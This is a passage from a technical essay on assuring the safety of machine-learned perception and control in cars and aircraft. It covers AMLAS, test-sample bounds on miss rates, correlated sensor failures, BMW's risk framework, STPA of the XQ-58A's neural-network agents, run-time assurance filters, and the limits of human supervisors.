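Suppose a regulator accepts at most one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million miles, on city streets by day at up to 30 mph. On those streets, a car comes across somebody it would hit without braking about once in 100 miles, or 100,000 times in 10 million miles. The car can therefore fail in one such encounter in 100,000. If a separate radar brake stops the car in nine out of ten of the encounters in which the camera's detector misses the person, the detector can miss one person in 10,000:

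> Allowed miss rate = allowed collisions per mile ÷ (encounters per mile × share of misses that nothing else catches) = 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻² × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴

Each figure needs evidence, and the radar's detection rate of nine out of ten is the easiest to get wrong. Engineers have to measure it on the pedestrians the camera misses, not on all pedestrians, because someone half hidden by a parked van may be hard for both sensors to detect.

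AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for organising this kind of derivation and the evidence for it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a car that must obey stop signs.

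| Stage | What the team does | In the stop-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Decides what the component must do for the car to be safe | Detect a sign early enough for the car to stop |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into scores that a model can meet or miss | Reach a set accuracy score in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects the images | Remove German signs that UK roads do not have, and add artificial images of heavy rain |
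| 4. Learning | Trains many models and picks one | Choose the best balance between missed signs and false ones |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on images its developers have not used | Find how thick the fog can get before the score drops too low |
| 6. Deployment | Checks that the model still meets its requirements in the car | Run it with the car's own camera and software |

At each stage, the team adds to the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the component is safe enough for its stated use. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, the process produces 34 items of evidence.

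The first two stages turn the rule into numbers. Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of signs in that distance to get the allowed chance of missing any one sign. They then use the number of video frames that show each sign and the car's stopping distance to derive three requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The second stage replaces these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which combines all three kinds of error and must be at least 0.90.

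These steps are in a sensible order, but Paterson and colleagues never give the acceptable number of missed signs or show how 95 percent follows from it. A detector could meet the requirement by finding every sign in 95 percent of its frames, or by finding 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finding the twentieth, which the car would then drive past. The combined score makes this harder to notice because fewer false alarms can offset more missed signs. However, they do ask the team to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the three original requirements.

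AMLAS also depends on somebody having already found the right safety requirements for the car. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes SACE, York's process for finding them, which covers the whole vehicle. It has eight phases, including one for what the vehicle should do when it leaves its intended conditions and nobody can take over. Two further analyses connect SACE to AMLAS. The first covers errors in the vehicle's picture of its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision, and the second covers decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect. In Uber's test car, the changing labels for Elaine Herzberg would come under the first and the one-second wait before braking under the second. An STPA could also supply the requirements that AMLAS starts from.

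### How many clean encounters are enough?

Once the team has an allowed miss rate, it has to show that the detector meets it. Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no misses, they can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run unlikely, by convention less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

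> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, and *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a detector misses no pedestrians in *n* encounters, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, the team therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. For one in a million, it needs about three million. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the team would then need about 4.7 million encounters to support the one-in-a-million claim.

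At one encounter per 100 miles, 30,000 encounters take three million miles and three million encounters take 300 million miles. Staging encounters on a test track reduces the driving needed, but the team has to show that dummies on a track are as hard to detect as people on a street. The bound also holds only for the mix of cases tested, so distribution shift can invalidate it. York's verification images can't establish the bound by themselves, because they deliberately over-represent difficult cases.

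### Errors that come together

Frames are much easier to collect than encounters, but using them to estimate how often a car will fail in an encounter requires an assumption about how misses in successive frames are related. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the same person in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability 0.01¹⁰, or once in 10²⁰ encounters, which is rare enough to meet any realistic requirement.

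Now suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to the detector, perhaps because of an unusual costume. The detector misses that person in all ten frames, so the true failure rate is about 10⁻⁴, or 10¹⁶ times the calculated rate. This problem would be almost undetectable in the frame test, because those pedestrians appear in only one frame in 10,000 and account for about one missed frame in a hundred.

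Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) noticed in *The missing link* that proposed safety cases for single perception components lacked the argument connecting a component's performance to the safety of the vehicle, and they offer a template for it. For the detector above, that argument would have to explain how misses in single frames add up to a missed person, which would expose the assumption that those misses are independent.

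Adding a second detector raises the same problem. If two detectors each miss a share *p* of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of *ρ* (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the chance that both miss the same person is:

> *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss one person in a million. With a correlation of 0.01, both miss about 11 in a million. The second detector helps as much as multiplying the miss rates suggests only if the correlation is about as small as the miss rate. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), three detectors with correlations of 0.01 reduce the test data needed by a factor of about 1,000, but showing better-than-human performance still takes at least 1.5 billion frames.

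Engineers can make detectors less alike. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a driverless freight train with two detection channels that have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Bad weather can still affect both cameras, so the analysis treats weather separately and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the channels fail independently in other conditions. That division is good, but the test needs a lot of data when failures are rare. For the two detectors above, 100,000 trials would produce an average of 0.1 joint misses without correlation and 1.1 with it, so testers could easily see one joint miss or none in either case.

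### Twelve images of one sign

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a neural network's performance target from a safety target for the aircraft. The network recognises no-entry signs at airports and sets off an alert if a taxiing aircraft gets too close to one. Pilots are still supposed to see the signs for themselves, so the assessors rated the loss of the alert as "minor", which allows it about once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree assigns part of this allowance to the network. Adjusted for the two signs that an average flight passes, that part allows the network to miss about one sign in 5,000.

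The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the pilot needs time to react and brake. This leaves little more than a second for detection, during which the system takes 12 images. It confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *m*, independently of the other images, the chance of seven or more misses is:

> Σ C(12, *k*) *m*ᵏ (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12

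For *m* = 0.1 this comes to about one in 20,000, well within the allowance. Pai therefore lets the network miss the sign in up to 10 percent of images. An earlier analysis of the same system had allowed 19 percent and required only five detections. By the formula above, a system built to those requirements would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice the allowance.

A network that misses a tenth of its images would therefore meet the allowance of one missed sign in 5,000 if its misses were independent. But the images are about a tenth of a second apart, so the misses will tend to cluster. If they always came twelve at a time, the network would still miss 10 percent of images but would also miss one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance.

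Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements. Testers may not rely on that assumption when they check whether the finished system meets the requirements. They must also check the requirement for whole signs, which by the 3 ÷ *n* rule takes about 15,000 signs without a miss. Pai calculates that testing the network image by image, at a stricter level of confidence, takes at least 26,393 independent images. Since twelve images of one sign aren't independent, the team would need thousands of separate approaches to signs for either test.

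The allowance of one sign in 5,000 can be this lenient only because the pilots are also looking for signs. If they come to rely on the alert and stop looking, the "minor" rating is wrong. Boeing's rating of MCAS similarly relied on a wrong assumption about the crew.

### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW designed its Personal Pilot L3 to drive on motorways in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver can look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the system's release and regulatory approval. Werling works for BMW. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, not the real ones.

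BMW's goal was a positive risk balance, which means people are safer on average with the system on than with a human driving. For each of three levels of injury, from light to fatal, the system's hourly rate must be below the human rate by a chosen safety margin. The system's rate excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human rate excludes the same kind of crash. A favourable average can also hide a danger to a small group, as with Waymo's cars and road workers.

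The engineers then divide the total allowance among hazardous scenarios. In one, the car in front swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. Suppose this happens once in 50 hours, a car that fails to react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow this scenario one death in a billion hours, the system can fail in one such encounter in two million:

> 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

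Nobody can stage two million encounters with a stopped vehicle. The design therefore has three channels, using radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In the example, the engineers stage 1,000 encounters, and the three channels miss the vehicle zero times, once and twice. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. This is an average estimate instead of an upper bound, so it is less cautious than 3 ÷ *n*, but it avoids treating a channel that has not yet failed as perfect. If the channels fail independently, at least two of them miss the vehicle with probability:

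> *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing only the complete system would require about 100,000 clean encounters to reach the same estimate, so testing the channels separately cuts the work by a factor of 100. That estimate is still 22 times the allowance, but about 2,450 clean trials per channel would meet it.

Again, the argument depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 makes two channels fail at once. The system would then fail at least 200 times as often as the engineers allow, yet there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 trials would include no such encounter. Such joint failures are realistic because, as Werling and colleagues point out, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background.

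An analyst can estimate the chance of injury with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a car's sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. An analyst who treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate how often they occur together. A computer then simulates many random encounters and averages the chance of injury across them.

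The framework combines measurements from several sources. Cars already on the road show how often a scenario occurs and at what speeds. Test cars with the new sensors show how well the channels work, and staged encounters on a test track provide data on rare cases. Accident records give the chance of injury for a given impact. The engineers also run experiments to find which conditions matter. In one illustration, they missed the effect of the stopped vehicle's angle in 100 runs that changed one factor at a time, but found it in 96 runs that covered every combination of four factors.

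The rest depends on assumptions. The simulation doesn't include programming errors or hardware faults, and BMW relies on following the industry's development standards to make those rare enough. Two effects count as independent if the diagram has no arrow or common cause linking them. A scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimated risk, and Werling and colleagues accept that no known method can guarantee a complete list of scenarios.

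The simulation can still lead engineers to change a design. In the stopped-vehicle example, the first estimate was about one severe or fatal injury per 900,000 hours, roughly seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. Most of the risk came from higher speeds. Because vehicles usually stop between lanes when the next lane is jammed, the engineers limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic beside it. They calculated that a tree falling between the car and the one in front would cause less than one severe injury in a billion hours, so they accepted that risk without a countermeasure. STPA has no step for accepting a risk because its estimated rate is low.

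Werling and colleagues report that the real system is performing as expected in service, but they don't publish its measured failure rates or estimated risk. Outsiders can therefore check BMW's reasoning but not whether the system achieved a positive risk balance.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Leveson would object to much of this. In her slides *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson (2024) argues that software and design errors have no probabilities, so analysts who add up risks either leave those errors out or invent figures for them. She also says that people are terrible at estimating risk and that nobody has shown probabilistic risk assessment to work. She asks whether a bad number is worse than none. AVIATE (2024), an aviation research group at the University of Illinois, raises similar objections in a presentation and cites two scientific evaluations,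 from the 1980s and 2002, as evidence that the method's results are unreliable.

Her example is a tank with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. If each fails to open one time in 1,000, a simple fault tree gives one explosion for every million times the pressure gets too high. But suppose the software records valve 1 as open as soon as it has sent the command. If valve 1 sticks shut, the software still shows it as open, so the operator leaves valve 2 shut. One stuck valve is then enough to cause an explosion, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

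Risk analysts reply that a regulator who allows a car on the road knowing that its detector will miss some pedestrians has accepted a miss rate, even if the regulator refuses to state it. Without a figure, the regulator cannot distinguish a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 from one that misses one in a million. Werling and colleagues add that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely verbal assessments. This is why ISO 21448 asks car makers for measurable acceptance criteria. Leveson suggests ranking findings by something other than likelihood, such as how well people could control or mitigate the danger. That would help a team decide what to work on first, but a regulator could not use it to tell when the car is good enough.

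The two sides agree more than they seem to about ordinary software. Civil aviation does not assign it a failure probability either. Pai explains that the guidelines omit such probabilities by design and rely on a rigorous development process instead. BMW excludes programming errors from its simulation for much the same reason.

A learned component is different because its errors are frequent enough to be counted and remain after the engineers have done their work. Pai points out that a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image. The randomness in its errors comes from which images it receives. In principle, this is also true of hand-written software with a bug, but engineers can usually fix a bug once they know about it, and they can't fix every error a detector makes.

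A measurable error rate therefore weakens Leveson's position. The claim that there are no probabilities for software no longer holds for a pedestrian detector, because we can measure how often it misses people in a known domain. Her objection still applies to inferring the car's safety from that rate. The Learjet's reverser logic followed its rule without error, and a better detector would not have removed Uber's one-second wait. Her valve example is also a case of dependence, the problem that turned one failure in 10²⁰ into one in 10,000. But the valves are linked through a message to a person, and no amount of testing the valves would reveal that link.

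Hybrid methods try to use both approaches. Analysts carry out an STPA to find the scenarios, then turn them into a Bayesian network and add probabilities. For the tank, they use the STPA to add an arrow from the stuck valve to the false message and another from the message to the operator's decision. Suppose the message stops nine operators out of ten from opening valve 2, while the tenth notices that the pressure is still high. The chance of an explosion is then about 0.001 × 0.9, or nine in 10,000, which is 900 times the simple fault tree's figure. If the message misleads only half the operators, the chance drops to five in 10,000, so including the arrows affects the result far more here than the exact probability does.

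But an optimistic analyst could keep the arrow and assume that the message misleads one operator in 1,000. The estimate would fall to two in a million, and nothing in the diagram would show that the assumption was wrong. Unlike the chance of an unknown design error, the share of operators misled is measurable. A team can put operators in a simulator with a stuck valve and a false message and count how many open the second valve.

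## What limits and supervision does a learned controller need?

Since training leaves some errors in any learned controller, engineers can assume that it may issue any command at any time and design the rest of the system to handle those commands safely. The US Air Force used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to do this before it let neural networks fly the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, for the first time in July 2023.

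### Three layers around a black box

Bowers and Thomas call the networks "agents". Engineers had trained them in simulation by reinforcement learning. Each agent received data on the aircraft's state, its safety limits and nearby objects, and commanded the throttle, roll rate and normal acceleration (how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down). The agents and the aircraft came from completely separate programmes.

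The test team had three layers of protection:

| Layer | Protections |
| --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Limiters clip each command to a minimum and maximum. A cut-off disables the agent if speed or altitude passes a limit. |
| Agent | Training teaches the agent to stay within the limits. The agent disables itself if it exceeds them. |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if it exceeds a limit. Briefings cover the unsafe things it might do. |

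After a cut-off, separate automation levels the aircraft, steadies its speed and gives control to the remote pilot.

The STPA took three sessions. The first lasted four days and covered the aircraft alone, the second lasted five days and added the agent, and the last took two days and examined the agent in more detail. The analysts focused on how the team would run the flights rather than on the internal design. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections could handle whatever it did.

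Because the analysts assume that the agent could do anything, they do not have to explain the network, but they also cannot count the agent's own safeguards as protection. The agent could ignore its training and fail to disable itself. Its safeguards may help in practice, but the safety argument has to rely on the aircraft's mechanisms and the people, and the analysts found gaps in both.

The limiters checked each command separately. Suppose an aircraft can safely pull 4 g or roll at 90 degrees a second, but not both at once. Limiters set to those two values would allow both at once. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could roll left, then right, then left again, a little harder each time, without any single command exceeding its limit. Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as extreme values.

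The automatic cut-off was hard to test because the team could not easily change its speed and altitude limits. To see whether it worked, they would have had to fly the aircraft into the real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set a temporary altitude floor thousands of feet above the real one and let the agent descend through it.

The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot could therefore wait for the agent to turn the aircraft when the agent had no control over it. The control structure does include a yes-or-no signal for whether the agent is in control, but it is presumably meant for a separate autonomy operator, whom the pilot might have had to ask.

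Bowers and Thomas conclude that the three layers were effective but imperfect. Because the design was already final, the team had to cover some gaps with extra test procedures, which they call heavy-handed. They don't report how often the protections acted in flight. Because the analysis treats the agent as a black box, it also can't show how much each gap mattered, since a well-trained agent might never produce a growing oscillation.

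### Finding the nearest safe command

Run-time assurance is a more capable kind of limiter. A separate monitor checks the controller's command against the state of the aircraft, and changes or replaces the command if it would break a safety limit. Some monitors switch to a planned escape manoeuvre, while others work as filters, making the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft safe. The US Air Force Research Laboratory cites the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as the most notable example of run-time assurance in use.

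*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The filter being tested keeps the wingman from hitting the lead or leaving the test range, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

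The Air Force had used STPA on a similar test before. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) compared the method with the service's traditional safety planning. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the wingman in that test had a conventional controller, and its collision avoidance system recorded when it would have acted but did not act. The safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. In Have Leash, the filter would be the main protection, with the pilot as a backup.

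Let *x* be the state of the two aircraft, such as their positions and speeds, and *u*ₙ the network's command. The filter repeatedly solves this problem:

> Find the command *u* that minimises ‖*u*ₙ − *u*‖², subject to *BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i*

The first expression is the squared distance between the two commands. If the network's command already meets every constraint, that distance can be zero and the command goes through unchanged.

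The constraints have to look ahead. A wingman at exactly the minimum distance from the lead has not broken the rule yet, but if it is closing fast, nothing can stop it from doing so. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a safe set, which contains only states from which some available command can keep the aircraft safe from then on. Each constraint has a margin *h*ᵢ(*x*), and a state is in the safe set if no margin is negative:

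> Safe set = all states *x* for which *h*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

Suppose the minimum distance is 100 feet, and the wingman is 300 feet directly behind the lead and closing at 50 feet per second. If it can reduce its closing speed by at most 10 feet per second every second, it needs 50² ÷ (2 × 10) = 125 feet to stop closing. It has 200 feet, so its margin is 75 feet:

> *h* = (distance − minimum distance) − (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × greatest braking) = 200 − 125 = 75

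At 70 feet per second, the wingman would need 245 feet but would be only 200 feet from breaking the rule. Its margin would be −45 feet, so it would already be outside the safe set.

The quantity *BC* in the filter's problem is a barrier constraint, which limits how fast the margin can shrink:

> *BC*(*x*, *u*) = rate of change of *h* under command *u* + *α*(*h*)

The function *α* is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin, so the wingman may lose margin quickly far from the boundary but may not lose any at the boundary. If *α*(*h*) is half the margin per second, a wingman with 75 feet left may lose at most 37.5 feet of margin per second. When the network commands a steady speed, the margin shrinks by 50 feet per second, which exceeds this limit. The filter then brakes by 2.5 feet per second every second, the gentlest braking that meets the constraint. If the network is already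 braking by 4, the filter changes nothing. When the margin reaches zero, the constraint requires braking of 10, the wingman's maximum.

A filter like this can handle the combinations that the XQ-58A's limiters missed, because it checks the whole command together with the aircraft's state, but someone has to write a constraint for them. A filter with constraints only for collisions and airspace could still let the network roll and pull too hard at the same time.

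### What the guarantee depends on

The filter is guaranteed to keep the wingman in the safe set only if its model of the aircraft is correct. Suppose the wingman can brake by only 6 feet per second every second, instead of the 10 the filter assumes. It then needs 208 feet to stop closing and has only 200, so it is already outside the safe set, although the filter still calculates a margin of 75 feet. Wind can cause the same kind of error. A filter that assumed still air would overestimate how well RL-STPA's forest drone could avoid a tree in a 9 m/s wind.

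The model also has to include the lead aircraft's motion, because if the lead slows sharply, the wingman closes faster than the filter predicted. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the lead to fly planned manoeuvres with only limited deviations. That is reasonable for a test, but a car's designers can't require the same of other drivers.

The filter also needs accurate estimates of the aircraft's state. If its distance measurement is two seconds old, a wingman closing at 50 feet per second is really 100 feet nearer than the filter registers, with 100 feet left in which to do 125 feet of braking. The STPA produced a set of requirements for the position reports that the lead sends to the wingman:

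- The lead checks each value before sending it and marks bad values as invalid.
- The wingman checks the values again when they arrive.
- All the values in a report come from the same moment.
- The wingman can tolerate small delays, and follows a contingency plan if it becomes too uncertain about the lead.

The checks would catch a position that jumped by a mile, but probably not one that was slightly late, so the requirement on delays is still needed. The problem is worse on a road because pedestrians do not transmit their positions. A car's filter would have to rely on a detector, and the detector's miss rate would limit what the filter could guarantee.

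Finally, a safe command must exist. When a wingman flies between the lead and the edge of the test range, every turn away from one may take it too close to the other. The filter's problem then has no solution, as in the aborted-landing example with low fuel and a strong crosswind. Designers can avoid some of these cases by defining the safe set for all the constraints together. Hobbs and colleagues also require a check that the wingman starts far enough from both the lead and the boundary. If the crew changes the boundary during the flight, the safety pilot must be flying at the time, and the system must alert the pilot at once if the change is not feasible.

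A recovery manoeuvre can itself be dangerous, so the STPA requirements keep the filter's manoeuvres within the limits of the aircraft's structure, its flight envelope and the pilot's body, and allow the filter to act only when necessary. The test aircraft also has its own monitor, which shuts off the whole experiment if a quantity such as the angle of attack goes out of bounds. The filter has to stay some distance inside those bounds, or the monitor will keep ending the tests, but Hobbs and colleagues do not specify that distance. They also say that designers should set acceptable rates for missed and false interventions, so even a filter with a mathematical proof has an allowed error rate.

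Have Leash would be easier to test than the XQ-58A's cut-off because the lead can be a simulated aircraft, which lets the wingman get dangerously close without risking a real collision. The team would test the filter with a scripted controller as well as the neural network, because a script can steer straight at the boundary on every run, while a good network might seldom need correcting.

If the filter cannot produce a safe command, it sends an error signal and control switches automatically to the safety pilot. The design therefore depends on a person in the cases the filter cannot handle.

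### How long does the supervisor have?

The wingman, closing at 50 feet per second, will use up its 75-foot margin in 1.5 seconds if nobody brakes. A safety pilot who needs two seconds to notice the problem, decide and act will be too late, even with full braking.

The filter makes it harder for the pilot to decide when to take over. Because it acts only when necessary, a working filter and a broken one look the same until the wingman is quite close. A pilot who takes over early may spoil a good test, but waiting to see whether the filter will act may leave no time to take over. Hobbs and colleagues specify a status signal that shows whether the filter is active, intervening, off, faulty or missing data. This helps with faults that the filter can detect, but it would not reveal an error in the filter's model of the brakes.

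Slower flight helps more. Hobbs and colleagues list several soft constraints, which the network learns to respect but the filter does not enforce. One is to close at less than 10 feet per second when the aircraft are between 100 and 300 feet apart. At 10 feet per second, the wingman in the example needs only 5 feet to stop closing, which leaves the pilot 195 feet, or 19.5 seconds, to spare. Another is to stay at or below the lead's altitude when the two are within 500 feet, so that the pilot can see the lead. Seeing the lead gives the pilot information that doesn't depend on the position reports. A pilot who watched only a display of those reports would share the filter's errors.

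The filter does not enforce these constraints, so the pilot has to decide whether to step in when the network breaks one. The STPA therefore requires that the pilot know the filter does not enforce them. Otherwise the pilot might have a process model in which the filter enforces every constraint.

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric air taxis, describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the result and so has to monitor the first. If the pilot lacks enough time, situational awareness or recent practice, safety assessors may not be able to count on the pilot to deal with a failure. Since the 737 MAX accidents, airworthiness authorities have asked two SAE committees to address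 assumptions about how pilots will respond to failures, but the industry still has no well-established guidance on how to validate them.

Pilots contribute to safety partly by handling malfunctions that no procedure covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in more than 45 percent of those cases the crew had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction. A filter can enforce only constraints written in advance, so it would be a poor replacement for these pilots.

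### Monitoring that nobody misses

Over-reliance develops because a supervisor can usually skip a check without consequence. Neogi and colleagues point out that delaying other work has immediate effects, while missed monitoring goes unnoticed while everything is going well. The operator in Tempe could look away repeatedly for the same reason. Airlines counter this by making monitoring an explicit duty of the crew, and new kinds of operation may need an equivalent.

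People may monitor poorly only when their role is passive. According to Neogi and colleagues, the report that critics often cite on human monitoring describes people as poor *passive* monitors. A supervisor who has to confirm each stage of a flight may do better than one who only watches, so designers have some control over how well monitoring works, though they can't make it perfect.

Researchers at Penn State tested different monitoring arrangements in a simulated drone delivery service, with five electric aircraft making 60 flights in a day. One aircraft had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when monitoring took place. No arrangement caught every problem without false alarms, and more monitoring meant more work and more messages for everyone. The agents were computer models,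 so the results show limits set by timing and information but leave out boredom and fatigue, which would make monitoring worse.

False alarms matter because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose one flight in 60 has a bad battery, and a check catches 90 percent of bad batteries but wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. Over 60 flights, the check produces on average about three false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so roughly three alerts in four are false. An operator who learns to ignore most alerts is behaving sensibly, but will eventually ignore a real one.

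Another NASA-funded team tried to reduce false alarms by letting software learn when a pilot wants a warning that the position sensors disagree. The learned preferences stabilized after about 35 trials with a scripted pilot, and learning a separate preference for each phase of flight reduced the false alarms. But the result depended on the starting values, and deciding when to stop training was, in the paper's words, "more an art than a science". Because the warning is learned, a pilot who dislikes interruptions could also train it to stay silent when it is needed, so designers would need to set a minimum level of warning that learning cannot remove.

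The feedback a supervisor needs follows from what the supervisor has to decide:

| What the supervisor has to know | Feedback |
| --- | --- |
| Who is flying | A direct sign that the agent is in control, not only that its mode is on |
| Whether the filter is protecting the aircraft | The filter's status, and a list of what it does not cover |
| What the network will do next | The network's current plan |
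| Whether the network's data are right | A separate view of the outside world |
| Whether to act now | An alert that leaves enough time to take over |

The last row needs a number, but the two seconds assumed for the safety pilot can't be used there. Bowers and Thomas give no reaction time for the XQ-58A's remote pilot. A designer would have to measure how long people take to regain control after hours of uneventful supervision, then time the alert for slow responders rather than average ones.

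### When several controllers share the job

An ordinary STPA table covers one controller's commands at a time, but supervision often fails between controllers, as it did in the aborted landing. Analysts can use two extensions of STPA to look for such failures directly.

*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, introduced STPA-Coordination. It adds to STPA four kinds of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Communication alone is not enough, because a pilot and an autonomous wingman can exchange every message correctly and still each expect the other to give way. Johnson applied the method to flying uncrewed aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, and found hazardous scenarios missing from the official hazard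 analysis.

*A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (Pennington, 2024) applies STPA-Coordination to AI wingmen that fight alongside human pilots, and identifies 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and 83 design considerations. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that modelling the wingman case took 54 hours; measured times for such analyses are rare. If those hours cover all 290 entries, the average is about 11 minutes each, which leaves little time to check whether each one is realistic. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) later presents the method as a way to engineer safe teams of people and autonomous machines.

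Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, tried it on real operators. In a five-day Norwegian certification course, trainees managed up to three drones at once and switched between two jobs, one directing the mission and the other looking after the aircraft. Three problems stood out:

- Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially just after switching jobs.
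- Frequent alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, and they missed cues or responded late.
- They were unsure which sensor the drones would favour and whether a drone would continue its task, even though its fallback procedures worked reliably when it lost its radio link or ran low on battery.

The uncertainty about the drones is the most relevant to learned controllers. The drones behaved reliably, but the trainees could not predict what they would do and so did not have an accurate process model. Stensrud and colleagues propose clearer signs of who has authority, alerts ranked by priority, and more simulator practice. They say the resulting changes improved the operators' awareness and coordination, but they give no before-and-after measurements and did not time any takeovers. The analysis rests mainly on two sessions flown on one day in February 2024, and high winds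 interrupted one of them.

Analysts use STPA-Teaming, described by Neogi and colleagues, to find dangerous combinations of commands from different controllers. These include gaps, where nobody acts; overlaps, where two controllers act against each other; and flawed transfers of authority. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of commands. If a pilot and an agent have five commands each, and each command is either given or withheld, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The analysts therefore group similar commands first and examine the details only where a group looks dangerous. MIT researchers examined 101 interactions among controllers in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to have more complicated forms of shared control than those already flying. The sample was not representative, but the finding suggests that this kind of analysis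 will be needed more in future.

Designers can also use STPA before they decide what the person will do. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) first derive the responsibilities that must be carried out to fly the aircraft safely, then compare ways of dividing them between pilot and automation. For the wingman, the filter could handle every collision that develops in less than a few seconds, and the pilot could handle the slower problems that nobody wrote a constraint for. Some failures leave the pilot no useful role. Neogi and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic fault in the rotor control system of an eight-rotor aircraft, where it is unclear what a pilot could do. An alert would not help much, so the designers would have to make the rotor control system survive the fault.

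## Who keeps the analysis valid once the system is in service?

A safety analysis depends on assumptions about traffic, users and data, and these can stop being true even if the system doesn't change. At Shell's plant in Moerdijk, for example, tests had ruled out a reaction with the catalyst, and that result was valid until the catalyst changed.

The earlier example derived a detector's allowed miss rate for a car limited to one collision in 10 million miles. The calculation assumed one dangerous encounter every 100 miles, a camera that misses one in 10,000 of them, and a radar brake that catches nine out of ten of those misses. If a scooter rental company moves into the city and dangerous encounters double, the collision rate also doubles, even though the car hasn't changed.

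### Watching the assumptions

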